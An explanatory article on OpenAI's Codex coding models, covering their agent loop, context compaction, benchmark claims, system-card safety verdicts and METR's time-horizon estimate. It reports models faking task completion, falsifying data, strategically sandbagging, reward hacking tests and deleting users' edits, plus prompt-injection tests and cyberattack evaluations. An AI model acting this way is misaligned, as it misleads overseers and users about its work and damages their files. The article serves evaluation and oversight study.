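# GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex: OpenAI's coding models for long tasks

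## The models and OpenAI's claims of day-long runs

GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex are language models that OpenAI released between September and December 2025. They are versions of GPT-5 and its updates, tuned for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading files, running commands and using the results to decide what to do next. Programmers use Codex from a terminal, a code editor or the cloud for jobs such as fixing a bug or reorganising a large body of code.

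The models became known for OpenAI's claims that GPT-5-Codex could work without help for more than seven hours and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (Codex-Max from here on) for more than 24. Much of AI research consists of writing and running code, so these claims were also relevant to how soon AI systems might do that research themselves.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by Codex engineer Bolin (2026), is the fullest public account of how Codex works. When a programmer types a request, such as to add a diagram to a project's documentation, Codex puts it in a longer prompt with standing instructions, a list of tools (the main one runs commands on the computer), the limits on what the agent may change, and the folder it is working in. Software turns this prompt into tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of an English word. The model then produces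 more tokens. If they form a request to use a tool, say to print the contents of a file, Codex runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user, which ends the turn. One request from a user can set off hundreds of these rounds.

The model keeps no memory from one round to the next, so Codex sends the whole history again each time, and the total amount of text sent grows roughly with the square of the session's length. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so OpenAI's servers can cache and reuse the earlier computation. With caching, the computation needed to run the model grows only in proportion to the session's length.

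Caching does not enlarge the context window, which is the most text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. The window holds both what the model reads and what it writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex* page lists a window of 400,000 tokens, or about 300,000 words. An agent that prints source files and long test logs can fill it quickly, and one that works for hours will fill it many times.

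### From codex-1 to GPT-5.2-Codex

The cloud version of Codex started in May 2025 with codex-1, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 tuned for software engineering. GPT-5-Codex followed on 15 September. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) presents it as a model for both quick exchanges and long unattended jobs, with special training in reviewing other people's code. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025), dated 13 November, briefly describes GPT-5.1-Codex as a variant of GPT-5.1 for long-running coding tasks.

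It was the default model in Codex for less than a week. On 19 November OpenAI replaced it with Codex-Max, which, according to *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), was the first of its models trained to keep working after its context window filled up. It was also the first that OpenAI trained to work in Windows. OpenAI released the last of the four, GPT‑5.2‑Codex, on 18 December. *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) lists better handling of long sessions, stronger performance on large changes to existing code, more accurate reading of screenshots and diagrams, and much stronger cybersecurity skills.

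OpenAI no longer offers any of these models. The Tech Outlook reported that OpenAI would remove GPT-5.1-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex on 14 April 2026 for people who sign in to Codex with a ChatGPT account. Developers could still use those three and GPT-5-Codex through OpenAI's API until 23 July, the shutdown date given in OpenAI's *Deprecations*. That page recommends GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, as a replacement.

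OpenAI released one more direct successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as combining the coding ability of GPT-5.2-Codex with the broader reasoning of GPT-5.2. After that, OpenAI more or less merged the separate coding line into the general one. By May 2026, its *Codex Models* page credited GPT-5.4 with the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex and recommended that users start with GPT-5.5. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5.3-Codex on 1 April 2027 and is directing its remaining users to GPT-6 Sol.

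### Training and thinking effort

OpenAI trained these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025) says that GPT-5-Codex was trained on real coding tasks in a variety of environments. The training aimed to make it write code in a style that human programmers would accept, follow instructions closely, and run tests repeatedly until they pass. Repeated testing probably explains much of the models' ability to work for long periods, because a failing test gives an agent something to work on next without instructions from a person.

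An agent working alone also has to report honestly on what it did, and OpenAI trained for this separately. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) reports that early versions of codex-1 often claimed to have completed impossible tasks, such as changing code that did not exist. OpenAI built practice environments with key files missing or the wrong project loaded, penalised reports that did not match the model's actions, and rewarded admissions that something was missing. On artificial test cases, the agent then correctly said it could not finish 85% of the time, up from 15%.

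OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions, such as deleting or reverting work, when they came across edits the user had made during a run. According to the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI therefore trained Codex-Max with a simulated user who made conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. Such conflicts are more likely in longer runs, because colleagues have more time to edit the same files.

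GPT-5-Codex also varied how many tokens of reasoning it produced before and between its actions. OpenAI ranked requests from its own staff by the number of tokens the model generated. On the tenth with the fewest tokens, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer than GPT-5. On the tenth with the most, it spent twice as long as GPT-5 reasoning, editing, testing and trying again. OpenAI did not say whether the two models were given the same requests, and its employees are not typical users, so the figures are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

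Users can also set the level of effort. Codex-Max added an "extra high" setting for jobs where waiting does not matter, though OpenAI still recommended medium for most work. OpenAI reported that Codex-Max at medium beat GPT-5.1-Codex on a standard coding benchmark while using 30% fewer thinking tokens.

### Compaction

For a run of many hours the context window is the binding limit, and Codex gets past it by compaction: it shortens the session's history when the window is nearly full, so that the model can carry on in a fresh one. As Bolin described it in January 2026, the process goes like this:

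1. Codex tracks how many tokens the session has used. When the count passes a set threshold, compaction begins automatically.
2. Codex sends the history to a dedicated service on OpenAI's side.
3. The service returns a much shorter list of items to stand in for the history. One of them is an encrypted item, opaque to the user, meant to preserve the model's understanding of what came before.
4. Codex puts the short list where the old history was and resumes the loop.

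The cycle repeats each time the context window fills, until the task is finished. In a cruder early version, the user typed a command, the model wrote an ordinary summary of the conversation, and that summary became the new starting point.

Codex already supported compaction when GPT-5-Codex came out in September, and any capable model can write a summary on request. OpenAI claimed that Codex-Max was its first model "natively trained" to work across several windows this way, but gave no details of the training. This probably means that the training tasks were too long for one window, so the model had to finish them from compacted histories and was rewarded only if those histories had kept what the later work needed.

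An example shows how much a long job depends on the summaries. Suppose a window holds 400,000 tokens, which is the real size, and take two invented numbers: each compaction leaves a summary of 20,000 tokens, and the job requires 3 million tokens of reading and writing, each token counted once. The first window holds 400,000 tokens of the job. Each later window has room for only 380,000, because the summary takes up the rest. Seven windows cover 400,000 + 6 × 380,000 = 2.68 million tokens, so the job needs 8 windows and 7 compactions. At the start of the eighth window, a 20,000-token summary replaces 2.68 million tokens, a ratio of 134 to 1. OpenAI allowed Codex-Max up to 10 windows in its cybersecurity tests, which would cover 3.82 million tokens on the same assumptions.

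Edited files survive compaction because they are on disk, outside the context window, and the agent can open them again. The reasoning behind the edits is more easily lost. A summary may leave out why an approach failed, or a condition the user mentioned only at the start, and the agent may then repeat the failed approach or break the condition with no sign that anything is missing. Vaughan (2026), in *Scroll*, a practitioner's commentary on Codex, calls compaction a form of amnesia because the agent loses whatever the summary does not capture. Vaughan contrasts it with a design by researchers at Alibaba and Columbia University, which keeps the history available for the model to query and which gained 37.4 percentage points on the hardest long-task benchmarks. OpenAI credited compaction with much of Codex-Max's progress on long cybersecurity exercises, though outside testers got little or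 uneven benefit from it.

### Seven hours and 24 hours

In *OpenAI Codex Team*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview from the time of codex-1, members of the Codex team described an agent that worked by itself for up to 30 minutes. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that "during testing" it had seen GPT-5-Codex work alone for more than 7 hours at a time on large, complex tasks, fixing test failures and delivering a successful implementation. In November it wrote that in its "internal evaluations" it had observed Codex-Max working on tasks for more than 24 hours. It gave no number of hours for GPT-5.2-Codex.

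These statements could describe one run or many, because OpenAI did not publish the number of runs. It also did not publish the share that ended in working code or the time a human programmer would have needed for the same tasks. The Decoder, an AI news site, noted at the time that the company had shared no details of the workloads. OpenAI's wording about success also became looser between the two announcements. In September, it said the seven-hour runs had produced a successful result. In November, its claim about 24 hours covered only working on tasks, and it mentioned success in a separate sentence about what the model "will" do. VentureBeat nonetheless reported that OpenAI had seen the model complete tasks lasting more than 24 hours. OpenAI showed one example, a trimmed and sped-up video of Codex-Max reorganising Codex's own source code, and did not give the running time.

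Even if OpenAI had published all of it except the human time, the difficulty of the tasks would still be unknown. Running time is how long an agent works by the clock, and it can increase for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as slow token generation, a test suite that takes half an hour, or an agent repeating the same steps without progress. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, saw this when Codex-Max became available to outside developers in December. Vals AI's *GPT 5.1 Codex Max* (2025) reports that the model was three times slower on a standard set of coding problems, for a gain of about 1%, although the problems were no harder than before.

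MLE-bench, one of OpenAI's own tests, gives an agent 24 hours to build an entry for a data-science competition. The agent may be waiting for a machine-learning model to train for much of that time, so a long run does not necessarily mean a hard task. OpenAI did not say whether its day-long runs came from a test of this kind. The time a skilled person would need is a better measure of difficulty. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Codex-Max would succeed half the time at tasks that would take such a person about 2 hours 40 minutes. This does not contradict OpenAI's claim of day-long runs, which refers to how long the model worked.

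The best-documented long run outside OpenAI in this period was by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) reports that Cursor set hundreds of agents to build a web browser from scratch. They ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. The agents used the general version of GPT-5.2, which Cursor had found to be a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, even though GPT-5.1-Codex was trained specifically for coding.

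Several earlier designs failed. At first all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file, which they locked while writing to it. They held the locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Without locks, the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. The design that worked had some agents plan, others carry out single tasks, and a judge decide at the end of each cycle whether to go on. It still needed regular fresh starts to stop agents drifting off course.

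When Cursor announced the resulting browser, the project's automated checks were failing and the published code had no build instructions. Cursor fixed this within days, and the programmer Simon Willison then built and tried it. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, found pages legible and mostly correct, with a garbled tab title and a huge plus sign near Google's search button. He was very surprised that something this capable had come so soon. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* for *Fortune*, reported that Cursor's chief executive said the browser "kind of works", and added that runs on this scale were expensive.

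Cursor's week-long run used a team of agents, each of which worked on a piece and started afresh, whereas OpenAI's claim is about a single model keeping hold of one task for a day. The first therefore doesn't replicate the second. However, anyone can inspect the browser's code, but not what Codex-Max produced in its 24 hours. Willison had also pointed out that a browser is a favourable project for an agent, since public test suites already exist to show when a feature works.

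### Benchmark scores of 2025

OpenAI's other evidence was benchmark scores, which at least show whether the model solved the problem. OpenAI published some of them only as charts, and the table takes two sets of scores from press reports of those charts: the refactoring scores from TechRadar's report on the launch of GPT-5-Codex, and the SWE-Bench Pro scores from The Decoder's *OpenAI updates Codex model, adds trusted access program for cyber defense*.

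| Benchmark | What it tests | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's refactoring test | Restructuring code in large, established projects | GPT-5: 33.9% | GPT-5-Codex: 51.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Writing a patch for a described problem in a real project (500 problems) | GPT-5.1-Codex: 73.7% | Codex-Max: 77.9% |
| SWE-Lancer IC SWE | Paid-for software jobs, checked by running the finished application | GPT-5.1-Codex: 66.3% | Codex-Max: 79.9% |
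| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work such as compiling code or setting up a server (89 tasks) | GPT-5.1-Codex: 52.8% | Codex-Max: 58.1% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Writing patches for realistic engineering tasks, in a harder set | GPT-5.2: 55.6% | GPT-5.2-Codex: 56.4% |

The three comparisons between GPT-5.1-Codex and Codex-Max are not like for like, because OpenAI ran the older model at high effort and the newer one at extra high, with compaction on. Willison's *Building more with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* reports that Codex-Max scored 76.5% on SWE-bench Verified at high effort, so a third of the 4.2-point gain came from the higher setting. The remaining 2.8 points are not much on a test of this size, where a score near 75% has a standard error of about 2 points. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 5 points, roughly the whole gain there. The jump on SWE-Lancer is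 harder to attribute to chance.

It is also unclear whether tuning for Codex helped much on the usual coding problems. Plain GPT-5.1 scored 76.3% on SWE-bench Verified, according to OpenAI, which is higher than GPT-5.1-Codex, although the test set-ups may have differed. GPT-5.2-Codex beat plain GPT-5.2 by less than a point on SWE-Bench Pro and by 64.0% to 62.2% on Terminal-Bench. The big gain was on refactoring, the work most like a long run, where GPT-5-Codex scored 17.4 points higher than GPT-5. One example task changes 232 files and 3,541 lines to pass a single variable through all of Gitea, a program for hosting code. However, the refactoring test is internal to OpenAI, so outsiders cannot rerun it.

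SWE-bench Verified has since become less useful as a benchmark. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI SWE-Bench Scores and Benchmark Results Explained* that OpenAI later confirmed leading models could reproduce some of the benchmark's solutions word for word from their training data. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the top score, 93.9%, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 85.0%.

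## What the system cards concluded

OpenAI also tests its models for dangerous abilities before release and publishes the results in a system card, along with its safeguards. Unlike a high score on a coding benchmark, which helps sell a model, a high score on a hacking test brings extra work and restrictions. For that reason the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2025), in *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, calls these tests almost the "honest" ones. The same incentive is a reason to look closely whenever OpenAI concludes that a model falls short of a threshold.

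### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it. OpenAI dropped the labels "low" and "medium" in April 2025, so a model that narrowly misses High now gets the same classification as one far below it.

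Automated tests come first. Each has a preset score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company, weighs the scores with other evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then decides.

OpenAI treated GPT-5-Codex, Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex as High in biology and chemistry, as it had GPT-5. It placed all three below High in cybersecurity, and Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex below High in self-improvement. The GPT-5-Codex addendum gives no separate verdict on self-improvement and refers readers to the assessment of GPT-5, probably because the framework normally requires no new measures for a fine-tuned version of a model below High unless there is reason to expect a big jump in ability.

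A model is rated High in biology if it could give meaningful help to someone with basic training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. Codex-Max scored 77% on questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, close to the experts' consensus score of 80%. It scored below the median scientist with a PhD at correcting errors in published laboratory procedures, and it refused every prompt in a third set of questions. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that a refusal is little evidence of the model's knowledge. These results did not affect the verdict, because OpenAI was already applying its High safeguards.

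### The cybersecurity tests

OpenAI classes a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A model could do so by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses that matter in practice. OpenAI studied past attacks that did severe harm and found that each had required skill in finding advanced weaknesses, in carrying an attack through from start to finish, and in doing so consistently. It linked these skills to three tests:

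- **Capture-the-flag** exercises ask the model to break into a program or system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI used professional-level exercises and credited the model if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded.
- **CVE-Bench** asks it to find and exploit real weaknesses in web applications, without the source code or a description of the weakness. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges and measured how often a single attempt succeeded.
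- **Cyber Range** puts it in a simulated computer network, where it has to plan an attack and combine several steps to reach a goal. One success in 16 attempts counts as a pass.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), the capture-the-flag score rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for Codex-Max in November. Mowshowitz, citing scores in the card's charts, puts GPT-5-Codex at 50% and reports a rise from 53% to 80% on CVE-Bench.

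OpenAI ran four of the simulated-network scenarios on all its recent models. GPT-5 passed none, GPT-5-Codex passed two and Codex-Max passed all four. Codex-Max also passed two of four new scenarios and got partial credit on a third, where it exploited an unintended configuration mistake. It failed the fourth and hardest, which required it to reach one machine through another over an unstable connection and then gain higher privileges there.

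OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.2-Codex as the most capable model at cybersecurity that the company had released. The model did slightly better than Codex-Max on CVE-Bench and set a new high on capture-the-flag challenges, but it passed 8 of 11 network scenarios, compared with 9 for Codex-Max. One of its 8 passes used an unintended route, in the same scenario for which OpenAI had given Codex-Max only partial credit a month earlier.

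### Why OpenAI did not call them High

OpenAI's main reason was that Codex-Max was inconsistent. It failed about one attempt in five on CVE-Bench, whose weaknesses OpenAI's own experts consider fairly straightforward. OpenAI argued that even occasional mistakes, if they persist, rule out large-scale attacks, partly because repeated attempts give defenders more chances to notice.

Passing a network scenario doesn't show that a model can solve it consistently either. OpenAI records a pass if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so a model that succeeds one time in ten would have an 81% chance of passing if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 0.81).

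The simulated networks also had no defenders or monitoring to interrupt an attack, and they contained fewer distractions than a real network. Because of such limits, OpenAI treated strong results on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High. Mowshowitz objected that a model that excels at every available test should count as High, and that OpenAI needs harder tests if it disagrees.

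The Safety Advisory Group recommended against classifying Codex-Max as High, but also told OpenAI's leadership to make the tests harder and speed up investment in safeguards. It wanted OpenAI to keep ensuring that outside testers could get the best performance out of its models, and to consider whether AI might cause severe cyber harm in ways the framework's definition leaves out.

### Irregular's results

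Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, found no improvement over GPT-5. Codex-Max solved 17 of its 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of 6 hard ones. GPT-5 had solved 17, 11 and 1. Irregular concluded that Codex-Max would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help and showed no sign of being able to automate attacks on well-defended targets.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is compaction. OpenAI let Codex-Max use up to 10 context windows in its tests, while Irregular had access to the software needed for compaction but too little time to experiment with it. Hacking fills context windows quickly because an attacker has to try many paths. Brundage asked why OpenAI could not have waited a few more days for Irregular to try compaction.

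Irregular's next test supports this explanation. In December it ran GPT-5.2-Codex with automatic compaction, the highest effort setting and up to 1,000 turns per challenge. Average success was 79% on simulated network attacks, compared with 37% for Codex-Max, and 80% on finding and exploiting weaknesses, compared with 41%. These figures came from medium and hard challenges only. Success at evading detection rose only slightly, from 43% to 49%. Both the model and the set-up had changed, so compaction may account for only part of the gain.

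Codex-Max did no better than GPT-5 when neither could make much use of compaction. If it had become much better at hacking, some of that improvement should have shown up within a single context window. Most of its gain therefore probably came from working for longer, which was also OpenAI's explanation. GPT-5.2-Codex later solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, another Irregular test, which requires a model to plan and carry out attacks in several stages. That outside result supported OpenAI's verdict, at least for that model.

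A case from December 2025 shows what Codex-Max could do with an expert directing it. Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at Privy, was using it and other coding agents to study a recently disclosed flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. According to OpenAI, he first asked the model to work out the flaw from the published fix, then tried many more prompts, all without success. He then guided it through the usual steps of a security investigation. While trying to reproduce the original flaw, the model came across odd behaviour that led, within a week, to the discovery of previously unknown flaws. MacPherson reported them to the React team, which published three vulnerabilities on 11 December.

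This is better evidence of practical use than any simulated network, because the software was real and nobody had planted the flaws. But MacPherson chose the method after the model had failed on its own, and other agents helped him. The case shows that Codex-Max could speed up a skilled researcher, which is much less than the automation required for High.

### Tests of AI self-improvement

A model rates High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI ran five tests on Codex-Max. One was SWE-Lancer, the set of paid software jobs on which Codex-Max beat GPT-5.1-Codex by almost 14 points. The table shows the other four, with figures Mowshowitz reports from the card's charts.

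| Test | What the model has to do | Earlier models | Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Reproduce AI research papers from scratch (10 papers) | GPT-5: 24%; GPT-5.1: 34% | 40% |
| MLE-bench | Earn at least a bronze medal in data-science competitions (30 competitions) | GPT-5: 8%; GPT-5.1: 12% | 17% |
| OpenAI pull requests | Reproduce code changes made by OpenAI staff, with hidden tests as the check | 45% | 53% |
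| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Find the cause of problems that delayed major OpenAI projects by at least a day (20 problems) | GPT-5: 2% | 8% |

OpenAI called this "modest improvement". The gains on the five tests range from 5 to 14 points, and several of the tests are small. On MLE-bench, for example, 17% is about five medals in 30 competitions.

Mowshowitz thought the last row was "a really big deal", because each problem was a real obstacle that had taken an OpenAI team more than a day to solve. But 8% of 20 problems is fewer than two solved on average. GPT-5.2-Codex scored about the same as Codex-Max on this test, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly lower. GPT-5.2-Codex did worse than Codex-Max on MLE-bench but set a new high on PaperBench.

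The verdict looks sound, even though the five tests measure what a model can do alone and the threshold concerns how much it helps researchers. A model could in principle speed up research a good deal while scoring poorly, but one that fails on more than 90% of the problems that delay OpenAI's projects is hardly equivalent to a good research engineer. METR reached a compatible conclusion using a different kind of test.

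### Deception and sandbagging

All of these verdicts depend on the model having done its best in the tests. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, might stay below a threshold it would otherwise cross. OpenAI asked Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, to look for sandbagging and for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers or users would not accept.

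According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, Codex-Max was about as capable of scheming as GPT-5, and about as inclined to do it. Like other models, it sometimes falsified data, broke rules, pretended to have finished a task or denied what it had done. On some tasks, Apollo found more faked completion and more strategic sandbagging than with GPT-5. Apollo suggested that Codex-Max might be more prone to reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. It still judged the model unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe through scheming. The faked completions matter more to ordinary users, and they show that Codex-Max still had a problem OpenAI had trained against in codex-1.

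Apollo also repeated the tests in which at least one run had exceeded 100,000 tokens, this time with compaction on. Performance improved slightly overall but fell in some settings. Compaction therefore seems to help most in work that produces a lot of text, such as hacking.

### Safeguards

Since an agent can delete files or leak data by mistake, Codex runs commands in a restricted environment called a sandbox. By default, the agent can't use the network or edit files outside the project folder. In the cloud version, OpenAI gives the agent its own isolated computer. Users can allow particular websites, and on their own machines they can approve commands that need to run outside the sandbox. Mowshowitz expected many users to approve such requests with little thought, so preventing mistakes would depend more on the model's training.

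As part of that training, OpenAI taught its models to ignore prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or a code file. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5-Codex ignored them 98% of the time and Codex-Max 100%. The attacks included attempts to stop the model's current task or to make it print "HACKED!" as its final answer. Mowshowitz took the perfect score as a sign that the test was too easy, since nobody claims to have solved prompt injection.

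Training with a simulated user's conflicting edits had a smaller effect. Codex-Max avoided destructive actions in 75% of test cases, up from 66% for GPT-5-Codex and 70% for GPT-5.1-Codex, and GPT-5.2-Codex reached 76%. The two newest models still failed about a quarter of the cases in a test OpenAI had designed for this problem, so anyone planning a long unattended run had good reason to keep backups.

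### GPT-5.3-Codex and the dispute over autonomy

In the Codex-Max system card of November 2025, OpenAI predicted that its models would cross the High threshold in cybersecurity "in the near future". It repeated the prediction in December, and Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI linked the growing risk to models that could work alone for longer.

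On 5 February 2026, eleven weeks after the Codex-Max card, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but could no longer rule it out because the model was the first to pass the marks OpenAI had set on all three tests.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench and met the consistency bar, which GPT-5.2-Codex had missed with 87%. The gap is about three attempts out of 102 (34 challenges with three attempts each), so it could easily be due to chance. The improvement was clearer on the simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, including the one with the unstable connection. Codex-Max had passed 9 and GPT-5.2-Codex 8. GPT-5.3-Codex again solved nothing in CyScenarioBench, and Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the High label "a conservative deployment posture".

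Later models removed most of the doubt. In March, OpenAI applied the High safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). In August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical for its next model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). In September, it confirmed that this model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical (*Safety overview*, 2026).

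The release of GPT-5.3-Codex also led to a dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its own rules. The framework lists three protections for a model rated High in cybersecurity: security controls, safeguards against misuse and, for large-scale use inside OpenAI, safeguards against misalignment (harmful actions by the model itself). *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and violations could cost them millions of dollars.

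OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, meaning that it could carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability and called the framework's wording ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

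The framework's wording gives OpenAI's reading some support, but not much. It mentions long-range autonomy when describing the risk from a misaligned model, but the requirement in the next column does not include autonomy as a condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, had said that a High rating in cybersecurity was "probably" enough to require the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI explained its reading in the GPT-5.3-Codex card on the day the model was released. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording beforehand.

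OpenAI may well have been right that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but this is harder to judge because OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes such as Terminal-Bench. Its claim that Codex-Max had worked for more than 24 hours does not settle the matter, since coding for a day is different from carrying out a complete attack. The GPT-5.3-Codex card includes more relevant evidence, and it is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours and 50 million tokens or more, but the failures on CyScenarioBench suggest that it did lack this autonomy.

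California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI promised to clarify its meaning in a future version of the framework. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version, after an unreleased model gained access to outside systems during the company's internal cyber tests.

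## METR's estimate of about 2 hours 40 minutes

OpenAI ran most of the tests in its system cards itself. METR, an outside nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, California, estimated how hard a task Codex-Max could complete. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded METR to test whether AI systems could do dangerous things on their own, such as greatly speeding up AI research or evading shutdown.

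### The terms of the test

METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Both sides informally understood that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. METR was free to publish anything that relied only on access that later became public, which probably covers most of the time-horizon estimate. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that relied on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

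The work took two weeks in November 2025. METR received an early version of the model on 4 November and another on 7 November, which OpenAI then named as the final one. On 12 November METR learned that a bug might have affected this version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a first draft of the report two days later. According to METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

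METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions. OpenAI said it had not suppressed any relevant abilities, had not directly trained the model to hide its reasoning, and had shared every technique it knew of that would drastically improve the results. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

### How METR gets from tasks to a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert takes to do tasks that METR predicts the model will complete successfully half the time. For Codex-Max, METR used 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from seconds to many hours.

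For most tasks, METR paid skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the work under the same conditions as the AI. It took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Where METR had no reliable timings, it used an expert's estimate. The model then attempted each task, usually several times, and a program marked each attempt as a pass or a fail.

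Finally, METR fitted a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and p(t) is the model's predicted chance of success. METR fits h, the 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the fraction is 1 and the chance of success is one half. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two reduces the odds of success by the same proportion as going from four hours to eight. METR gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

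### The result

METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Its estimate of the 80% time horizon was about 30 minutes. For GPT-5, the 50% estimate was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% estimate was 26 minutes.

The two figures for Codex-Max are enough to draw an illustrative curve. With h at 162 minutes and an 80% chance of success at 30 minutes, β is about 0.82. The curve then predicts that the model would complete about 69% of tasks that take a person one hour and 29% of those that take eight hours.

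The interval is wide mainly because the result depends on which tasks METR happened to include. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing a new sample from its task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. The set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so a few of them could move the curve a lot. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, similarly complains that there were only about 14 tasks in the range that mattered most that year, which was a few hours long. Most of these were cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning problems, and OpenAI had said it was targeting those skills in its Codex models. The post does not accuse AI companies of training for METR's test, but if the training concentrated on such skills, the time horizon would overstate progress on other software work.

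The comparison with GPT-5 is more reliable than either estimate alone. Both models attempted the same tasks, so a set that happened to be too easy would raise both results. Codex-Max's time horizon was 18% longer than GPT-5's, a small improvement.

### How much the figure depends on METR's choices

| What METR changed | 50% time horizon of Codex-Max |
|---|---|
| Nothing (main result) | 2 h 42 min |
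| Counted reward hacks as successes | about 3 h 50 min |
| Left out 7 faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Did both | about 5 h 15 min |
| Used the Codex scaffold (on a somewhat different set of tasks) | under 1 h |

The model sometimes passed a task by cheating. METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 attempts, and it flagged 27 as possible reward hacks. People reviewed those 27, confirmed 14 and marked them as failures. In earlier data the monitor had caught 95% of known cases, so it probably missed few.

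Those 14 attempts were about 4% of the total, but counting them as failures lowered the estimate by more than an hour. METR was right not to count them as successes, because the model had not done the work. But the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried, so the estimate may slightly understate its ability.

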